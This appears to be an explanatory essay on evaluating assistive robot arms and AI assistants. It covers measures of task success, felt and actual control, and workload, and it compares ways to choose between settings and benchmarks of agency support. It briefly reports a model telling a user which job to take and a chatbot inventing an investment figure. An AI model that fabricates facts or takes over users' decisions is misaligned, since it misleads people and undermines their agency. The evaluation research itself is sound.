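Researchers need to record both task success and users' ratings of felt control, along with actual control, workload and preference. If they relied on ratings alone, they could approve a robot arm whose stop button does nothing, while success rates alone might not show that an owner will soon stop using the arm. They also need to explain how they choose between systems that do well on different measures.

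### What to record

| Measure | How to record it for the robot arm |
|---|---|
| Task success | How often the cup ends up in the gripper, how long it takes, and every drop or collision |
| Felt control | Separate ratings of the movement and the result, some of them before she knows the result |
| Actual control | How many scheduled attempts to stop or redirect the arm work |
| Workload | The NASA-TLX questionnaire after each block of reaches |
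| Preference | The mode she picks for a reach that matters to her, after trying them all |

The software can also log the disagreement angle, and researchers can calculate empowerment in simulation, but neither replaces asking the user.

Evaluators can learn little from a good result about how much effort the user put in. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (2026) examined four tasks that people did with AI and found that users could put in very different amounts of work for results with identical quality ratings. Users' own ratings did not consistently reflect these differences.

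*HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for people working with AI agents, reports results separately from measures of how the work was done, including the share of steps the human took. That share is easy to log, but it doesn't measure how much control the person had. Someone who clicks "approve" after every agent action takes half the steps without changing anything the agent does.

### What a single score hides

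Inui and Ryu (2025), in *SoftNash*, compared eight modes of a pen-shaped handle that could physically guide the user's hand. Twelve people used it to follow a moving target for one minute in each mode. The conventional guidance pushed the hand firmly towards the target. Six modes used a new controller, with softness ranging from 0, which was still firm, to 8, which mostly gave way to the user. In the remaining mode, the handle gave no help.

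| Guidance | Average error | Sense of agency (1 to 7) | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | About 9 mm | 2.05 | 44.0 |
| Softness 0 | About 9 mm | 2.68 | 43.9 |
| Softness 1 | About 9 mm | 3.68 | 32.5 |
| Softness 2 | About 9 mm | 5.39 | 26.8 |
| Softness 3 | About 9 mm | 5.28 | 35.4 |
| Softness 5 | About 11 mm | 5.66 | 44.7 |
| Softness 8 | About 14 mm | 6.18 | 57.8 |
| None | About 15 mm | 6.37 | 65.0 |

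Inui and Ryu also calculated a combined score from 0 to 1 that gave equal weight to accuracy and to how little the handle worked against the user's movement. The score was higher without guidance (0.831) than with conventional guidance (0.761), even though errors were about two-thirds larger. Without guidance, the handle never pushed, so it couldn't work against the user and automatically got the maximum for that half of the score. The score also left out workload, which was highest without guidance.

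Multiplying scores is stricter than averaging them. *RealCLI* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use the command line, multiplies task success by a score for collaboration, so that a high success rate can't make up for poor collaboration. But an agent that scores 0.9 for success and 0.4 for collaboration gets the same 0.36 as one that scores 0.6 for both. Someone choosing between them would need the separate scores.

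A single satisfaction rating can also hide the difference between success and control. In *Kolab* (2026), an AI model watches a video of a professional working with an agent and predicts how satisfied the person was, from 1 to 5. The model is instructed to consider the accuracy of the output, the effort saved and whether the person could override the agent. A 3 could therefore mean that the agent did excellent work but the person couldn't override it, or that the person had full control but the work was poor.

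Combining task success and felt control into a single score means giving each a weight. Researchers who average the two with equal weights treat a point of felt control as worth a point of success, often without saying so.

### Three ways to choose

Suppose a clinic tests four invented settings of the woman's robot arm.

| Setting | Success | Felt control (1 to 7) | Overrides that work | Workload (0 to 100) |
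|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 70% | 6.5 | 100% | 60 |
| Gentle | 82% | 5.7 | 98% | 45 |
| Strong | 90% | 4.2 | 95% | 35 |
| Rigid | 85% | 3.5 | 60% | 25 |

If the clinic averages success and felt control into one score, the winner depends on how it scales the two measures, a choice few readers would notice. If it converts the control ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, Manual wins with 80.8, just ahead of Gentle with 80.2. If it instead gives the worst of the four settings 0 and the best 100 on each measure, Gentle wins with 66.7 and Manual falls to 50.

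**The frontier.** A setting is on the frontier if no other setting does at least as well on both measures and better on one. Rigid is not on it, because Strong has both more success and more felt control. The other three are, and the clinic can show how much felt control is lost at each step between them. Moving from Manual to Gentle raises success by 12 percentage points and lowers felt control by 0.8 points, a gain of 15 percentage points per point of control lost. Moving from Gentle to Strong raises success by 8 percentage points and lowers felt control by 1.5 points, a gain of only about 5 per point, so a buyer might reasonably choose Gentle.

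The frontier depends on which measures the clinic includes. Rigid is the least tiring setting, so it would rejoin the frontier if the clinic included workload. Sampling error also matters, because a setting can miss the frontier by a margin that would reverse in another sample.

If we treat the five errors of about 9 millimetres in Inui and Ryu's experiment as equal, the frontier consists of softness 2, 5 and 8, and no guidance. Replacing conventional guidance with softness 2 raised the sense of agency by more than three points with no detectable loss of accuracy. The trade-off began only with guidance softer than softness 2, and the gain in agency from softness 2 to 5 was small enough to be chance.

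The clinic could **set a minimum for felt control**, such as 4, the midpoint of the scale, and choose the most successful setting that meets it. Here that would be the strong setting. This resembles a proposal by Collier and colleagues to set assistance at a level that maintains the user's sense of agency and still comes close to the best performance.

The winner depends on the minimum. It would be Gentle at 5 and Manual at 6, so the clinic should fix the number before it sees the results. The average rating can also meet the minimum while many users fall short of it. If half of them rated Strong at 6.0 and half at 2.4, the average would still be 4.2. It would be better to require that, say, nine in ten users reach the minimum. A second minimum, for how often overrides work, would stop a manufacturer from passing with a fake control.

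**Let each user decide.** Suppose a user would give up *r* percentage points of success for one more point of felt control. She should choose the setting with the highest value of

success + *r* × felt control

Strong scores highest if *r* is below about 5.3, Gentle if it is between 5.3 and 15, and Manual if it is above 15. This is a weighted sum, like the clinic's average, but it uses her own weight. In practice she wouldn't need to give a number, because she could try the settings and choose the one she prefers. Her own results might also differ from the averages. If she had steered by hand for years and succeeded 90 per cent of the time, she could choose Manual without lowering her success rate.

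| Method | Choice |
|---|---|
| Average, full scales | Manual |
| Average, worst to best | Gentle |
| Frontier | Manual, Gentle or Strong, with Gentle a likely choice |
| Most success with felt control of at least 4 | Strong |
| User who would give up 20 points of success per point of felt control | Manual |

### A study that could support the choice

Each participant should use every setting, so that differences between people can't pass for differences between settings, as they may have in Kim and colleagues' study. The order must vary as well, or the later settings will benefit from practice. Four orders are enough for four settings:

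| Group | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manual | Gentle | Rigid | Strong |
| 2 | Gentle | Strong | Manual | Rigid |
| 3 | Strong | Rigid | Gentle | Manual |
| 4 | Rigid | Manual | Strong | Gentle |

Each setting appears once in every position and directly follows each of the others once. This balances out the effects of practice, tiredness and contrast with the previous setting.

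Before participants choose a setting, researchers should tell them how often each one succeeds and how often they succeed by hand. Otherwise, someone who refuses help because she underestimates it will look like someone who values control. Researchers should collect ratings of felt control before sharing these success rates, because knowing how much the software contributed could change participants' ratings.

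The starting setting should also vary between people, to show how far a default like the one on Collier and colleagues' dial pulls them.

Participants' choices need real consequences, because people can be careless about a pretend meal. A participant could choose a drink she wants and receive it only if the arm delivers it. The drink can be cold, since spilling it would be disappointing enough without the risk of a burn.

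The study should include people with different motor impairments as well as experienced users, because students can't represent the people who will depend on the arm. More than half of Collier and colleagues' participants were between 18 and 24. The study should also report each group's results separately, because an average could hide that help benefits beginners but not experts.

Finally, the researchers should repeat the measurements at home over weeks, so that the novelty wears off and any loss of skill has time to show. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents meant to preserve human agency, proposes asking whether repeated support leaves people more, equally or less able to act alone. Possible warning signs include fewer attempts to act independently and more distress when the agent is unavailable.

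Such a test needs a baseline, so the woman should steer without help at the start and again after several weeks. It also needs a comparison group that practises without the software. If she has a degenerative condition, that alone may make her steer worse the second time.

### What reviews of current research find

Few studies come close to this design. Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2026) reviewed empirical work on human autonomy and the sense of agency around robots and found only 22 studies, published between 2011 and early 2024. Most were short laboratory studies of a single task. Only two interview studies offered any insight into longer-term effects on people's lives.

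The studies were also hard to compare. Studies of autonomy usually measured whether people felt they were acting willingly and in line with their values, while studies of the sense of agency measured self-reported control or intentional binding. No study connected the two approaches. Only two of the 22 used the same questionnaire, four relied on single questions, and four did not define the concept they studied.

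Glawe and colleagues excluded robots that need a human operator, so their counts don't cover research on arms like the woman's. But that research has some of the same problems. Collier and colleagues adapted one questionnaire, Inui and Ryu adapted another, and both teams tested people only briefly.

Researchers also often fail to explain why control matters. In 57 of the 161 papers that Bennett and colleagues reviewed, the value of agency or autonomy was implicit or unclear, while 21 papers treated it as good in itself. Evaluators need to decide why control matters before they can judge whether a system provides enough of it. A reliable stop button may be enough if control matters only because it prevents accidents, but if control is good in itself, losing it is a harm even when nothing goes wrong.

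### Is there an ideal amount of control?

Some researchers think designers should aim for the best level of control rather than the highest. Glawe and colleagues cite research suggesting that computer assistance becomes counterproductive beyond a certain point. Elettari and Wykowska propose in *Too Much or Too Little Control?* that people are most motivated by a medium sense of agency, which they call the "sweet spot".

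A study by Elettari and Wykowska is still under way. Participants memorise a string of letters, find them on a screen and steer a cursor to each one, while the computer distorts the cursor's path by varying amounts. They can accept or refuse harder rounds with more letters to remember. Elettari and Wykowska predict that participants will accept the most hard rounds when they have a medium level of control. Even if this is right, the result may not apply to assistive AI, because distorting the cursor reduces participants' control without helping them do the task.

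Glawe and colleagues also report seemingly contrary evidence from research on autonomy as a psychological need, which has found no level at which people have too much autonomy. But autonomy in that sense means living by one's own values, which someone can do while software steers the gripper. A person using the arm might be best off controlling it only partially while having as much control as possible over how they spend their day.

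In Inui and Ryu's data, the sense of agency was highest with no help and showed no peak at medium levels of help. Workload was lowest at softness 2, where accuracy was as good as with firm guidance. The results therefore support a medium level of help, but not treating a medium sense of agency as a goal in itself.

### Benchmarks for AI assistants

The benchmark *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on six assistant behaviours that should support a person's agency. For each behaviour, one language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users, and another scored the replies.

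| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Respecting a user's unusual values | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim unprompted | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to be a partner or professional adviser | 33.0% |
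| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial missing information | 24.2% |

An overall average would also hide large differences here. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall, but they had the lowest score of any developer's models on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1 per cent.

People also disagree about what supports agency. An experienced user, for example, may prefer a quick answer based on a guess over a clarifying question. When 468 people rated a sample of the replies, the scoring model's ratings agreed moderately with their average (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement). A typical person's ratings agreed less with the average of the others (0.32). Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the model's scores as a target.

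Each of those tests consisted of a single message. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) ran 48,540 conversations of up to six turns between ten newer models and simulated users. They scored helpful behaviours separately from the avoidance of harmful ones.

| Area | Helpful behaviour shown | Harmful behaviour avoided |
|---|---|---|
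| All areas | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Learning and skills | 45.9% | 16.3% |

In one conversation, a simulated user was weighing a stable job against an offer in another city. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, at first helped the user compare the two. When the user grew frustrated and demanded an answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." Archiwaranguprok and colleagues treat this as replacing the user's decision. But a real user could still have taken the job after that reply, and she might have felt ignored if the model had kept refusing to give an opinion.

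The simulated users tried to provoke failures, so these rates probably overstate how often models fail in ordinary use. The majority verdict of outside experts matched the automated judge's in 83.3 per cent of the cases they reviewed. But the experts were judging the assistant's behaviour, and no real users reported how much control they felt.

*AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) also evaluates timing. In its benchmark, one model watches a simulated student reason through a problem and decides whether, when and how to step in. Researchers could score a robot arm similarly by recording whether it helps before the user needs it.

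A high score on any of these benchmarks is a reason to expect that an assistant supports agency, but not evidence that it does. To test this, researchers would have to give real users high-scoring and low-scoring assistants and measure what the users feel, what they can change, and what they can later do alone.

### Which measure should come first?

**Task success should matter more than felt control when errors harm others or the user can't recover from them.** If a visitor gets scalded, the user's sense of control doesn't help the visitor. Yet in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, participants wanted the most control over such tasks, including making a snack for a child with allergies. Half of them mentioned the high risk and wanting more agency.

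This objection is weaker than it looks. One participant wrote, "I only trust myself here", which suggests that people wanted control partly to prevent mistakes. If steering by hand is safer, it will rank higher under a rule that puts success first.

Success in ordinary tests can hide how badly things go when the machine fails. Elettari and Wykowska suggest that a weaker sense of agency can make it harder to step in, and give the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 as an example. One crash can't establish that a lost sense of agency was to blame, but evaluators should still make the software fail on purpose and count how often the user recovers. *HAS-Bench* has a related measure. It takes the tasks an agent fails alone and calculates the share that succeed once a human takes part.

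In daily living and personal projects, felt control may matter more than task success. If the woman drops a biscuit, she is the one affected, and making her own tea may matter more to her than having it quickly. *Preserving Sense of Agency* cites research linking a greater sense of control to better health in older adults, though this link doesn't show that one causes the other.

Someone who feels in control of an assistive gripper but rarely gets her tea with it will have to call a carer, which leaves her with less control over her day. Those who rank felt control above success can reply that evaluators should ask about both kinds of control. That is a good reply, but to make it they have to accept that success often affects how much control people feel they have.

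People can also feel capable when they shouldn't. A medical student interviewed by Beacock and colleagues asked a chatbot for investment advice and noticed only after a long exchange that it had invented a key figure. He laughed it off and didn't become more cautious. Personal projects can have serious consequences, so felt control shouldn't come first just because a project is personal.

One option is to go by whatever the user chooses, since people differ in skill and in what they care about, and the same person may want different help on different days. Choosing may itself increase felt control. Some participants in *Preserving Sense of Agency* said that deciding to buy and use a robot would make them feel more agency over it, even if it acted alone.

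It is usually better to let a user try the settings, show her the results and ask her again after a few weeks than to choose for her. She may still choose badly, because users stick with defaults, misjudge how much a tool helps them and may not notice a skill fading. Developers also decide which options exist. But a clinic that chooses for her can make mistakes too, and it knows less about what she wants. *Preserving Sense of Agency* describes the risk of "robot-mediated paternalism", in which a robot acts for a person's supposed benefit without her knowledge or agreement.

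Her choice should be limited when it puts other people at risk. The case for overruling her is weaker when only she could be hurt, even permanently, because adults are allowed to take serious risks in other parts of their lives. The clinic could require a high success rate and a working stop button before the arm carries boiling water near a visitor, and leave the settings to her when she makes tea alone.
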